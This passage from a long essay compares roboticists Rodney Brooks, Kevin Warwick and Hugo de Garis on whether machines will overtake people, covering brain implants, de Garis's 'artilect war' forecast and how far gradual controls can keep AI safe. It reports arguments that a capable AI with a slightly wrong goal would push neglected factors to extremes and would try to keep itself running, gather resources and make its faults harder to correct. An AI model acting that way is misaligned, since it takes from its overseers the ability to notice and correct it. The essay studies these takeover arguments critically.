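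Brooks expected healthy people to get implants next. In Fresh Air's *Rodney Brooks* (2002), a radio interview, he compared implants to plastic surgery, which began as a way to repair bodies and became a way to alter healthy ones. A blind person might get a retinal implant to see, and then somebody would sell a deluxe version that switches to infrared at night. Brooks didn't think it far-fetched that people would have a wireless internet connection in the brain within 20 years. In the Edge piece, he imagined examiners banning pupils from switching theirs on during college entrance tests, and soon afterwards setting tests that hardly anyone could take without one.

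In MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots* (2002), Brooks said that people would put more robotic technology into themselves over the next 30 years or so. They would also start building robots from biological materials, until people and robots were made of the same stuff. He called this the crux of his argument. Colleagues at MIT had already engineered *E. coli* bacteria to do very simple computations, and he speculated that people might one day grow a table instead of growing a tree and cutting it down. In a conversation with Edge from about the same time, he said our bodies and our technology might be indistinguishable in 50 years.

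Brooks concluded that the "robot-people" would stay a step ahead of the pure robots, because whatever made a robot stronger or smarter could also be put into a person, who would keep their human abilities. In *The Robot Invasion Is Coming*, Brooks (2010) also expected people to merge with robots because his own generation, the baby boomers, would want replacements for body parts that wore out.

Even if Brooks is right at every step, people as they are now still come to an end. He wrote in *Flesh and Machines* that "we will be taking over from ourselves", in a passage reproduced on a Stanford University lecture slide, *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*. In *The Panasonic Professor*, the blogger goatchurch (2007) reported on Brooks's talk that year at the Singularity Summit, a conference about machines more intelligent than people. Brooks said that by the time such machines appear, "we will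 be long gone, but in a positive way".

Brooks's view is closer to Moravec's than it first sounds. But Moravec expected humanity's successors to be separate beings, whereas Brooks expected them to be people who had changed gradually and by choice, so nobody would have to step aside for them.

Brooks's argument that merging with machines would protect people from a robot takeover applies only to people who have implants. He expected cultures to accept implants at different speeds, and pointed out that organ transplants were routine in the United States but unacceptable in Japan. If so, perhaps billions of people would remain without implants for decades, and pure robots could still take over from them.

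A review in the online magazine Mindjack (2003) criticised the book for ignoring the divide between people with access to technology and people without it. The reviewer quoted Brooks's idea that workers in poor countries could operate household robots in rich ones over the internet, which Brooks thought would be fairly well-paid and pleasant work. Those workers would presumably be among the last to get brain implants.

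### Why he talked about robots' rights

Brooks believes that people are already machines. In *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?*, an essay that appeared partly in *Time*, Brooks (2000) argued that we consist of organic molecules whose interactions a large enough computer could model. Since we have emotions, desires and consciousness, he reasoned, some machines already have them, and he saw no reason in principle why a machine without flesh could not.

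Both of his reassurances draw on this belief. If a body is a machine, replacing part of it is an engineering job and violates nothing sacred. If a robot's wants and feelings are also machinery, its builders can choose whether to include them.

O'Reilly's critical chapter about the book is titled "Flesh and Machines: The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks", and Brooks does state the belief more often than he defends it. Molecular biology gives good grounds for thinking that nothing in a cell breaks the laws of chemistry, but it doesn't show that silicon can do everything cells do. Brooks partly conceded this, because he suspected that scientists had overlooked some principle that separates living things from today's machines. He called it "the juice" and, according to the Mindjack review, admitted that this was not very scientific.

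His belief also led him to ask how people would treat robots before asking how robots would treat them. Kismet, a robot in his laboratory, was a mechanical head that followed faces with its eyes and pulled back if someone came too close. About 300 members of the public had talked to it, although it did not understand words. The students who worked beside it sometimes switched it off because they could not concentrate while it kept looking at them with a longing expression. On Fresh Air, Brooks asked whether people would still call the robot's side of such a relationship a simulation after ten years.

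Brooks told Salon that people had an unfair bias against machines, and compared it to the way many whites in the nineteenth century had refused to regard Africans as persons. In the *Time* essay, he predicted several kinds of robot. Some would be appliances, like refrigerators, that people could run day and night without guilt. Others would gradually gain people's sympathy, until people wanted to treat them as ethically as they treat animals, and eventually as ethically as they treat one another.

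But a robot that can want the vote can also want things that people would refuse to give it. Brooks discussed robots' wants mainly as a reason to be kind to them. In 2008 he wrote that he dreamed of building a robot that people would feel bad about switching off. He was also confident that people would get rid of robots they didn't like, but a robot they felt bad about switching off would be harder to get rid of, even if it behaved badly.

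He was less sure that anyone could build a robot with a human mind. He told Salon that raccoons are dexterous but nobody thinks they are smart enough to build a robot raccoon, and that people might not be smart enough to build a robot human. He also doubted that people could upload their minds in the next three or four hundred years, because a person's consciousness might be too closely tied to their own brain and its development. He differed greatly from Moravec on this point, and his doubts about uploading gave him a good reason to expect people to improve their bodies instead.

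### How his merger differed from Warwick's

On 4 March 2002 Brooks said on Fresh Air that a professor in England had just connected an implant to his nervous system, and that some ethicists called this immoral. He must have meant Warwick, although Warwick's operation was still ten days away. Brooks expected people to worry about where the human ends and the machine begins, but said he was not lying awake over it.

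Warwick and Brooks both expected people to have electronics in their nerves and brains, and both thought healthy people would want them. Warwick wanted people to hurry, because he expected intelligent machines to dominate anyone who had not joined them. Brooks saw the implants as consumer goods that would also keep people safe from robots, whether or not buyers thought about it. If people turned out not to want the implants, Warwick could have argued that they were making a terrible mistake, while Brooks would have lost one of his two reasons for not worrying about robots.

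Warwick and Brooks also differed on who would be left out. Warwick said openly that people without implants would become a subspecies. Brooks wrote as if nearly everybody would eventually adopt the technology, as they have glasses and laser eye surgery. His version is kinder, but he gave little evidence for it beyond the spread of earlier medical treatments.

Warwick reviewed the book, published in Britain as *Robot*, in *Now monkeys control robots* (Times Higher Education, October 2002). He agreed with its main message, which he summarized as robots being out and cyborgs in. But he complained that Brooks knew robots at first hand but was "a mere reporter" on implants, and hardly looked beyond MIT. Brooks described an experiment in which signals from an owl monkey's brain moved a robot arm at MIT, and looked forward to sending the forces on the arm back to the monkey. Warwick replied that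 researchers were already doing this with people. He was one of them, and had spent that spring with an electrode array in his arm, though he didn't mention this in the review.

The complaint is fair, and it matters for the argument. Brooks could speak with authority about how slowly robots were improving, but he was guessing like anyone else about how quickly implants would improve.

### Whether implants keep people ahead

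*The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a condensed version of a special report in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, includes an essay by Brooks. He thought people and robots were likely to merge before a standalone superhuman intelligence appeared.

The merger Brooks predicted has not happened so far. He thought a wireless internet connection for the brain was plausible by 2022, but no such product exists. Neuralink said in September 2025 that 12 people had its device, and in January 2026 that its trials had 21 participants. Most have severe paralysis and use the device to move a cursor, type or control a robot arm. In 2025, a team at the University of California, Davis gave a man who could no longer speak clearly a synthetic voice driven by signals from his brain. Listeners could understand somewhat more than half of the words. The devices help these patients greatly, but they restore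 only some of the abilities that healthy people already have.

The data rates are low. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, a little slower than its own engineers using a mouse. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, so sending a page of 3,000 letters at that speed would take

*3,000 ÷ 8 = 375 seconds*,

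or about six minutes. A language model writes such a page in seconds. While a few dozen people were learning to move cursors by thought, AI systems overtook most people at programming and mathematics.

Brooks himself has since given a good explanation for this. In his 2026 blog post *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he points out that copying a program costs nothing, so software can spread faster than hardware, though even software usually takes 20 years or more. An implant is hardware that also needs clinical trials and a surgeon. His argument in 2000 was that people would stay ahead by adopting the robots' technology, but they can't adopt it as fast as engineers improve it.

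An invented example shows how much a delay could cost. Say that computing power doubles every two years and that a chip takes ten years to get from the laboratory into a patient's head. On the day of the operation the implant is five doublings behind the newest machines, which makes them

*2⁵ = 32 times*

as powerful. If the patient keeps it for another ten years, the gap grows to ten doublings, or about a thousandfold. The person is still ahead only if the human brain contributes more than the implant lacks.

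An implant could avoid this by serving only as a link to a computer outside the body, which its owner could replace every year. The person's gain would then depend on the link, which currently runs at 8 bits a second. The link would also have to carry more than movements and speech. In Zorpette and Horgan's collection, the implant researcher Andrew Schwartz said that no one had any idea how the brain encodes memories, so an engineer would not have known what signals to send to add one.

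People might also stay ahead by using AI without an implant. In the same collection, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that a well-trained person with a good computer could already look very smart. Hundreds of millions of people now use language models in roughly this way. The models make them more capable, but can also work without them, and a person adds less as the model improves. Brooks's "step ahead" depends on people always adding something the machine lacks. That may remain true of manual skill and common sense for a long time, but it is already doubtful in mathematics and programming.

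### Whether people would stop a bad robot in time

Brooks also had an argument that didn't depend on implants keeping people ahead. He told Salon that nobody would build a superintelligent robot from scratch. People would build robots incrementally over 20, 30 or 40 years, "decide when we don't like uppity robots" and put controls in them. He had built his own robots incrementally, debugging each layer of control before adding the next. When the interviewer asked about an evil genius, Brooks compared this to somebody building a 747 in the backyard.

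The argument has worked well for household robots. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks mentioned that the Roomba vacuum cleaner has triply redundant ways of detecting drops such as stairs. Buyers don't want a vacuum cleaner that falls downstairs, the fault is obvious when it happens, and the manufacturer loses money until it fixes it.

Brooks argued in the same article that people need not worry about malevolent AI for a few hundred years. He said an AI would need intentions of its own, a deep understanding of people and hands dexterous enough to outdo them before it could be evil towards us. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). The reply quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had told Brooks and others that the trouble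 comes from a system that is good at making decisions but has a slightly wrong goal. If the goal depends on only some of the things the system can change, the system will often push the others to extremes.

A small example makes this concrete. A household robot has 60 minutes to divide between vacuuming, *v*, and keeping the cat away from the hot stove, *c*. Its score counts only the floor it cleans, at 2 square metres a minute:

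*score = 2v, where v + c = 60*.

Every minute spent on the cat lowers the score by 2 points, so the best plan is *v* = 60 and *c* = 0. The robot neglects the cat without any hostility, because its owner forgot to include the cat in the score.

Brooks could answer that the owner will notice the cat and correct the score, which is probably true of a vacuum cleaner. But his argument depends on people noticing each fault while it is still small, and being willing and able to remove it. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Such a system might make its faults harder to see or correct, and Brooks did not explain why people would catch them early.

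Gradual change can also hide a large total. Imagine that every year people hand over 5% of the decisions they still make for themselves. No single year would alarm anyone, but after 30 years they would be making

*0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21*,

or about a fifth, of the decisions they started with. Warwick worried about this sort of dependence. Brooks more or less predicted it at the 2007 summit, where, in goatchurch's summary, he suggested that people and machines might have changed so much by the turning point that nobody would notice it. He liked to say that the arrival of superhuman machines would be "a period, not an event". A slow arrival gives people more time to react, but they can't object to a change they haven't noticed.

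The 747 comparison is half right. By Brooks's own account, training a new version of a large language model costs billions of dollars, so no lone genius will do it in a backyard. But anyone who gets hold of a finished model can copy it cheaply, which isn't possible with a 747. The comparison also assumes that the danger comes from amateurs, but a large company could build a dangerous machine as professionally as Boeing built the 747, perhaps while competing with a less careful company.

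A famous person's dislike of some kind of robot won't stop everyone else from building it, as Brooks himself once showed with a harmless example. He told Edge that his group had a robot that wandered the corridors looking for electrical outlets and plugged itself in, and that the next step was to make it hide by day and come out at night. He wanted to build robot vermin like those in an old science-fiction story, which have no off switch and squeal when picked up. He planned this partly to provoke thought and partly "just because Bill Joy was afraid of them". Joy, a computer scientist, had published a well-known warning about self-reproducing machines in 2000.

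At the summit, Brooks said it was time to write rules into the Geneva Conventions about whether robots may choose their own targets. The proposal is sensible, and by making it he conceded that, for weapons at least, people have to agree on a limit in advance rather than rely on their gradual preferences.

### Kurzweil's review

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to reach human intelligence by about 2029, reviewed the book for *Wired*. In *Review of Flesh and Machines*, Kurzweil (2002) praised Brooks as a teacher and liked his answers to people who thought AI impossible. The two agreed that computers would match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades, but disagreed about what else was needed.

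Brooks had complained that Kurzweil offered no recipe for the software. Kurzweil replied that scientists would find it by reverse-engineering the brain, that is, by studying how its parts work and copying the principles. Brooks had also said that Kurzweil overlooked the hormones and other chemicals that bathe the brain. Kurzweil thought these carry little information and are easier to model than neurons. He answered the objection that minds need bodies by saying that a roboticist should know how to supply one, and that a virtual body in a virtual world might be enough.

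Brooks does not seem to have answered the review. He returned to Kurzweil's ideas in the *IEEE Spectrum* essay, where he called the arguments for a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence plausible but far from certain. He wrote that more computing power had made many problems easier, but that AI still needed fundamental breakthroughs. He added that computation might turn out to be the wrong way to think about some parts of intelligence.

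Neither man described the route AI took. Kurzweil had proposed reverse-engineering the brain, but today's language models were not built that way. Brooks notes in his 2026 posts that their artificial neurons follow a design from about 1960 and are extremely primitive compared with what neuroscientists have learned since. The models also lack hormones and bodies, yet they learned to write and reason. On language, then, Brooks was too pessimistic about what computation could do without a body, and Kurzweil was closer to the truth. The same conclusion does not carry over to robots that have to use their hands.

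### What Brooks thinks now

In 2002 Brooks told MIT Technology Review that nobody had a clue how to make a computer recognise ordinary objects, and that the problem was waiting for "an Einstein-or three". Ten years later, neural networks took over the field. His *IEEE Spectrum* essay then listed four abilities that any general AI must have, and said that creating a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100:

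- the object recognition of a two-year-old
- the language of a four-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

By late 2026, AI systems are well past the language requirement and can name most everyday objects in a picture, but no robot can use its hands as well as a six-year-old. AI systems can also explain people's motives in writing, although it is hard to say whether that amounts to a child's social understanding.

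Brooks has not shortened his timetable. He told The New York Times, in a profile The Star reprinted as *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (December 2025), that he planned to write a book on why people won't create human-like intelligence for another 300 years. In his 2026 posts, he expects that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and that none will understand people as well as a six-year-old does before 2050.

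He is especially scornful of companies that promise humanoid robots for every home. He predicts that the dexterity of the robots on sale will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036. The companies mostly train their robots on video, and he thinks video leaves out what fingers learn by touch. He also thinks walking humanoids are unsafe because they can fall on people, and says he wouldn't go within three feet of one. He doesn't object to the human shape itself. He built his first humanoid, Cog, in the 1990s, and his business partner Anthony Jules told the newspaper that the current craze was "kind of his fault".

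Other roboticists disagree with parts of this. Some want to add touch sensors, or to train robots on data recorded while people operate them remotely. Pras Velagapudi of the humanoid company Agility Robotics thinks a robot can be useful well before its hands match human hands. But Brooks has the better record on home robots. His companies have sold tens of millions of them, and in the summer of 2026 he had yet to see a laboratory robot that could get around almost any ordinary, cluttered American house. Robohub reported in November 2026 that AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of the field, lists AI with a physical body among the great open challenges.

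His record on AI without a body is weaker. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, which was a good guess, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models. He describes them as producing something that sounds like an answer, and recalls ChatGPT giving him detailed instructions for using software functions that did not exist. He credits newer coding assistants with real progress, however. He argues that companies make such tools useful by limiting what they can do, and he expects the main contest of the next ten years to be over ways to do this.

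In 2002 Brooks argued that people would add controls step by step as they built the robots. He made a similar argument in January 2026, but wrote that nobody had yet invented the controls for most uses of language models. By then, hundreds of millions of people were using the models.

Brooks now rarely mentions the merger. Every January he scores his forecasts for self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and he has recently added predictions about quantum computers and new kinds of neural network, but he has made none about brain implants. His reassurance now rests mostly on his expectation that the technology will take a long time to develop.

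MIRI had already pointed out a problem with that in 2015. Brooks had cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI to show that everyone was guessing. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, found it curious that Brooks was then confident such machines were too far off to worry about. If nobody knows when they will arrive, it could be early or late. MIRI added that having 200 years until the first such machine would be little comfort if making one safe took 250.

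## De Garis and the fear of a war over intelligent machines

Hugo de Garis shared Warwick's fear of machines far more intelligent than people, but he thought people would kill each other before any machine ruled them. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) predicted that humanity would split over whether to build such machines and fight a war that killed billions. "Artilect", from "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine vastly more intelligent than a human. A version of *The Artilect War* came out as a printed book in 2005.

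De Garis was only partly a roboticist. Born in Sydney in 1947, he studied mathematics and theoretical physics, worked in the computer industry and earned a doctorate in AI in Brussels in his forties. He then spent eight years in Japan, working mostly on hardware for evolving artificial brains, and called himself a "brain builder". Researchr, an index of computer-science papers, lists a 2001 paper he co-wrote about a brain for a life-sized robot kitten. But while Moravec, Brooks and Warwick all had machines that moved around a room, de Garis in early 2001 had circuits but no working brain to put in a robot.

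### Circuits for a robot kitten

The method came from his doctorate, for which he evolved a network of 16 artificial neurons that made a pair of stick legs walk across a computer screen. The network had 16 × 16 = 256 connections, and eight bits stored the strength of each, so a string of 2,048 bits described the network. His program, a genetic algorithm, started with random strings and measured how far each one made the legs walk. It deleted the worst, copied the best with small random changes, and repeated this hundreds of times. This let de Garis select a network by its measured performance without having to understand how it worked.

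He wanted to join thousands of such networks into one brain, but ordinary computers were too slow. With the engineer Michael Korkin he developed the CAM-Brain Machine, built from chips that a string of bits can rewire. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) explained how it would grow a circuit inside a block of 13,824 cells (24 × 24 × 24). Each cell holds a six-bit instruction, such as "grow straight" or "turn left". A few cells start as neurons and send out growth signals, which turn the blank cells around them into branching fibres. The machine then feeds pulses into the finished circuit and scores the output against what the designer wanted, and the best circuits pass on their instructions to the next generation.

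A single circuit could take 60,000 trials, each with up to 1,000 updates of every cell:

*60,000 × 1,000 × 13,824 ≈ 829 billion updates*.

An older machine from MIT needed up to 69 minutes per circuit, and at that rate 10,000 circuits would have taken about 500 days. The new machine would make 150 billion updates a second. De Garis and his co-authors promised a circuit in about a second, but by their own figures the longest runs would take five or six seconds, still about 750 times faster than the MIT machine.

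People would then connect up to 32,000 circuits by hand to form a brain. The design had room for roughly 40 million neurons, which only added up one-bit pulses and fired when the total passed a threshold. In software simulations, the group had evolved one circuit that halved its input and another that traced a sine wave.

Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* describes the plan for the kitten, Robokoneko. Its brain would stay in a computer and control the body by radio, much as with Moravec's Cart. A schedule on the Krasnow Institute's website gave the end of 1997 as the completion date for both the kitten and the machine. Then the manufacturer took the chips off the market, Korkin had to test the remaining stock himself, and the machine was not ready for real experiments until mid-2000.

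By early 2001 there were four of these machines, and de Garis could evolve a circuit that detected whether a line was moving up or down. He could not get other circuits to evolve, and he had no theory to explain why. In 1993 he had announced that he would build a billion-neuron brain by 2001. He thought that a machine with room for 75 million neurons was "not bad", but admitted that he still had no artificial brain. His laboratory in Brussels went bankrupt later in 2001.

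He tried again in China. *The China-Brain Project* (De Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009) described a four-year project with a budget of 10.5 million yuan to evolve 10,000 to 50,000 circuits and use them to control a robot. The team had also meant to evolve circuits for the robot's motors, but dropped the idea when they saw how well the manufacturer's software worked. De Garis retired in 2010.

### From household robots to an asteroid

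The argument of *The Artilect War* begins with hardware. De Garis expected computers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, and a handheld object contains around a trillion trillion atoms. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as the book, put the speed of such an object at 10⁴⁰ operations a second and the brain's at 10¹⁶. The ratio is

*10⁴⁰ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10²⁴*,

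or a trillion trillion. This compares switching speeds and not intelligence, as he half conceded when he wrote that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's speed but far from intelligent. He thought the missing knowledge would come from molecule-sized robots exploring the brain. Those robots don't exist, and memory chips still use far more than one atom per bit. AI became capable by another route, so his first premise has lasted better than his reasons for it.

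De Garis's second premise is that nobody could guarantee how artilects would behave. In his own work, he could not predict what a large collection of evolved circuits would do, and he expected artilects to be far too complex to build except by evolving them. So he called it naive to think that engineers could install something like Asimov's laws of robotics, and added that a clever enough machine could remove them. Modern neural networks pose the same problem for Moravec's built-in laws, because their makers also reward good performance without designing what happens inside.

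De Garis then expected people to divide into two groups, which he called Cosmists and Terrans. Cosmists would want to build artilects, almost as a religious duty, and would accept some risk of human extinction. Terrans would accept no risk, so they would insist that the machines never be built. Each side would see the other as monstrous, because Terrans would be fighting for every human life, while the most fanatical Cosmists would count one artilect as worth a trillion trillion people.

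In his scenario, household robots improve every year until their owners become uneasy. Opponents sabotage companies and murder their bosses. After a serious incident, such as a robot poisoning a family's drinks, the United Nations bans further progress. The Cosmists begin operating in secret. A few hundred of them, posing as miners or a religious order, move to an asteroid to work on artilects and a weapon such as an engineered plague. When the Terrans find out, each side has the means to destroy the other.

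In the 2008 paper, the war instead starts when the Terrans seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists while they still can. The Cosmists have anticipated this and strike back.

De Garis admitted that the later steps were speculation. He had also tried to interest the philosopher Peter Singer, who replied that he couldn't decide between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

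De Garis had less to prove than Warwick, however far-fetched the asteroid sounds. He had to show only that enough people would believe machines might dominate them, not that machines would. He also distinguished a war between people and artilects, in which he thought people would have no chance, from the war that the Terrans would start against the Cosmists to prevent it.

### Checking the death toll

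De Garis called the result "gigadeath", meaning billions of deaths, and got the figure by extending a graph. The 2008 paper gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. From 1815 to 1945, on the lower figure, the toll rose fiftyfold in 130 years. If it kept growing at the same rate for another 145 years, a war in 2090 would kill

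*50 million × 50^(145/130) ≈ 3.9 billion*.

So the arithmetic barely works. If the Second World War is taken to have killed 100 million people, the same calculation gives 17 billion deaths, far more people than anyone expects to be alive. A straight line through the same points gives only 100 to 210 million deaths.

The forecast depends just as much on the starting figure. Historians often put the Napoleonic wars at several million deaths, and starting the curve at 5 million lowers the forecast to about 650 million. The Utah Statesman's *Professor predicts bleak future of war and machines* reports that de Garis told students those wars killed "tens of thousands". If that means 50,000, the curve predicts 111 billion deaths. The graph also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which by most estimates killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s. That is as many as his figure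 for the First World War, which was fought with much newer weapons.

He also cited figures for total political deaths in the twentieth century. The figure was about 200 million in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on a website of Kurzweil's writings, and about 300 million in 2008. Those totals include purges and genocides, so they don't belong on a graph of single wars. A large nuclear war might well kill billions because of the number of warheads, but the graph's three points add little evidence for that, and they can't show that a war will happen.

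### Whether people would form two camps

De Garis's one piece of evidence for the split was a vote he held at the end of his lectures, asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually between 40% and 60% did.

The voters had chosen to attend a talk about artilects, and de Garis gave them only two answers. He noticed that most of them were "highly ambivalent". A yes-or-no vote sorts ambivalent people into two groups without making them hate each other. Many would presumably have picked a third answer, such as building slowly or stopping at a safe level, if he had offered one. He called the choice binary, yet his own scenario includes a ban that allows machines up to a fixed level of intelligence.

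The votes also fit badly with the rest of De Garis's scenario. He used them to argue that the conflict would be bitter because the sides were so even. But he expected most people to side with the Terrans once they were frightened, and probably every government to follow. That would leave a small group of outlaws against the rest of the world, a conflict the police could usually handle. To make it a world war, he had to assume that the outlaws had a secret colony and a better weapon than anyone on Earth.

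### Whether the dispute would end in war

People have argued bitterly about nuclear power, cloning and genetically modified crops, and a few have turned to sabotage or murder, but none of these arguments became a war. De Garis could fairly reply that none of them put the whole species at stake. He preferred to compare his dispute with the one between capitalism and communism, which did cause wars. But the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, largely because both expected that such a war would destroy them.

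The same fear should restrain his Terrans. Suppose that killing 5 million Cosmists would certainly save 8 billion people from a danger that has probability *p*. Counting only lives, the killing saves more than it costs if

*p × 8 billion > 5 million*, that is, if *p* is above about 1 in 1,600.

This is roughly how de Garis thought Terrans would reason, and it shows why even a remote risk could seem to justify murder. But if the war kills 4 billion people, *p* has to be above one half. The Terrans' reason for starting the war therefore gets weaker as the death toll he predicted gets larger. He also thought that the Cosmists would keep coming back after each defeat and eventually win, in which case the Terrans would be sacrificing billions of people only to delay the Cosmists' victory.

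War could still come if the Terrans expected a quick victory, as governments often have, or if they cared more about the survival of the species than about the number of dead. It seems more likely to start between countries than between people with opposing philosophies. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor because it feared what Iraq would do with the reactor, and a government might attack a rival's AI laboratories for a similar reason. De Garis thought rivalry between the United States and China would make AI hard to stop, but he gave that rivalry a much smaller part in starting the war.

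### The Cyborgs

Some people told de Garis that humanity could avoid the war by merging with machines. In 2001 he called this naive, because it would work only if everyone changed at the same speed. He imagined a mother who adds a speck of advanced computing matter to her baby's brain. The speck can do so much more than the brain that almost none of the child's thinking is still human, and in his view she has in effect killed her baby. He told much the same story with a grain of sand in an undated Vice interview, *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*.

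He thought Terrans would hate such people, whom he called Cyborgs, as much as they hated artilects, and would become more paranoid because they couldn't recognise Cyborgs. He gave Cyborgs a larger role over time. In 2001 he treated them as a complication and mostly set them aside, and in 2008 he called them "arguably" a third camp. In *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), a blog's copy of an article in his voice, they are one of three sides in the war.

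His point about speed is good, and it also applies to Brooks, who expected cultures to accept implants at different rates. But a gradual merger would blur the line that the Terrans want to defend. A man with a cochlear implant is plainly human, and if his grandchildren have slightly better implants than their neighbours, it is hard to say which of them is the enemy. De Garis compared an ordinary baby with one that had a trillion times the computing power, and left out everyone in between. He did admit that a future in which everybody became a Cyborg was "harder to judge" than his other ways out.

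### Why he carried on

De Garis wrote that he was publicly a Terran, because he was raising the alarm, and privately a Cosmist. For about ten years he had presented both sides without choosing, but after his friends called him a hypocrite, he decided that he was a Cosmist at heart. He wanted people to remember him as the father of the artificial brain, and was horrified that they might remember him as the "father of gigadeath". The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he said he had lived for years with what that meant.

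De Garis's main reason for continuing was awe. He said building artilects was a religion for him, and he thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if humanity never built them. Geraci places him among the "Apocalyptic AI" writers, who borrow from Jewish and Christian hopes of salvation. The label fits his Cosmist side, but he promised no salvation to people on Earth, and he told readers he feared for his own grandchildren.

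He also argued, more practically, that it was too early to stop because human-level AI was decades away and robots would take over dull and dangerous work until then. He thought the public should have time to debate the matter and ban artilects if it wished. But de Garis had not decided when he would stop, which made his position less reasonable. He asked himself whether he would go on if he were certain that billions would die. His "cold Cosmist side" said yes, but the rest of him found the idea repulsive, and he did not resolve the conflict.

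### How long the climb takes

He kept making the prediction after he retired. In *Hugo de Garis on AI*, a Singularity Weblog interview from about 2012, he still predicted that the war would come in the second half of this century and kill billions.

In his 2001 glossary, de Garis defined "climbing time" as the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the point where that intelligence increases out of control. He thought that if the climb took less than about five years, people would not have time to form camps and there would be no artilect war, but that ten years might be enough time. He didn't expect the climb to begin before 2030, by which time he thought Cosmists would be able to leave the planet.

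The rise of machine intelligence seems to have begun early. Four years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI is already ahead of most people in much intellectual work. The people building it work openly for large companies on Earth, and most of their opponents use petitions, lawsuits and votes. If machine intelligence runs away within the next few years, de Garis's reasoning implies that the war he feared between people will not take place. He thought people might then have to fight the machines instead.

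## What in robotics explains the different verdicts

Moravec, Warwick, Brooks and de Garis all thought machines could in principle become as intelligent as people, and all had spent years getting machines to do much simpler things. The table shows their other similarities and their differences.

| | Moravec | Warwick | Brooks | De Garis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Computer science | Telephone apprenticeship, then electrical engineering and control | Pure mathematics, then computer science | Mathematics and theoretical physics, then AI |
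| Main machines | Stanford Cart, robots with grid maps | Seven Dwarfs, arm implants | Allen, Cog, Kismet, iRobot's products | CAM-Brain Machine |
| Where the machines' behaviour came from | Programming | Trial and error | Design, layer by layer | Artificial evolution |
| Funding | US Navy research money, later his own company | A European grant at Newcastle, then industry links at Reading | US Defense Department: 95% of his laboratory's research money, later about 65% | Laboratories in Japan and Brussels, then a Chinese project worth 10.5 million yuan |
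| Audience | General readers | General readers, newspapers, schoolchildren | General readers, customers | General readers, lecture audiences |
| What intelligence meant | Skills that need enough computing power | Many abilities, which differ between people, animals and machines | Coping with the real world | Mostly processing capacity |
| People and machines | Parent and child | Rivals | The same kind of being | A cause of war between people |
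| Verdict | Machines will replace us, and we should be glad | Machines will dominate anyone who does not become a cyborg | People and robots will merge | A war over the machines will kill billions |

A feature of the four men's work can explain why they disagreed only if it varied with their verdicts. All four spent years struggling with clumsy machines, so that experience cannot explain the disagreement.

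### Robots that people program and robots that learn

The type of robot Warwick and Brooks built does not explain why they disagreed about the future. Both built machines that reacted to their sensors without a detailed map, yet Warwick expected machines to dominate people and Brooks said this would never happen.

Another difference in method matches the verdicts more closely. Brooks and Moravec mostly worked out in advance how their robots should respond. Warwick's robots learned part of their behaviour by trial and error, and de Garis selected circuits by their scores without having to understand them. Of the four, only Warwick and de Garis doubted that people could control intelligent machines.

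The roboticists who feared succession themselves gave machines' ability to learn as a reason. Warwick told Abram that a machine that learns "can make decisions that you don't know about". He compared it to a small child, whose parents can't foresee what the child will conclude from experience. He thought a robot would be even harder to predict, because it may have senses that people lack. His interest in such machines went back to the early 1980s at Newcastle University, where he worked on a robot that had to find a bolt or a screw in a pot of mixed objects and pick it up. He remembered being annoyed that books of the time listed creativity as unique to human brains.

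Brooks's robots surprised people too. When Allen drove away from a goal it could not reach, it seemed to have given up, but Brooks could trace this to a module he had designed. Someone who can explain each surprise has less reason to worry about the next one. Warwick could read the numbers a Dwarf had learned, but he could not predict from them what it would learn next.

Four people are very few to support any explanation, though. There are six ways to pick two people out of four, so an irrelevant trait that two of them happen to share has a one-in-six chance of picking out exactly the two who doubted control. If someone tries five unrelated traits of this kind, the chance that at least one of them fits is

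*1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.60*.

The men's stated reasons match their methods, which makes coincidence less likely here. But their methods explain only what they thought about control, not whether they minded losing it. Moravec now accepts that nobody can specify the motives of a neural network, and he is still calm. De Garis expected no control at all and wanted to build artilects anyway. On that question the men differed in their values, which they could not have learned from working with robots.

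### Failed robots and robots for sale

All four men had plenty of failures but drew different lessons from them. Repeated failures might reasonably suggest that intelligent machines are a long way off, but Moravec blamed slow computers for the Cart's five-hour journeys, so he expected the problem to shrink as computers improved. Brooks blamed the usual design and replaced it. De Garis could not get most of his circuits to evolve in 2001, but this barely changed his forecasts.

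Warwick drew his lesson from the half-marathon robot that had chased the sun. In 2019 he told Abram that some of the students were in tears when it crashed. He said the robot was "looking at the world in a different way to us" and was following its instructions without doing what they really wanted.

Warwick took the crash as a sign that a robot can pursue a goal its makers did not intend, which is close to the problem Stuart Russell later raised with Brooks. Most people would conclude instead that robots are stupid. Both readings are reasonable, because this robot was far too limited to be dangerous, but a much more capable machine could make the same kind of mistake.

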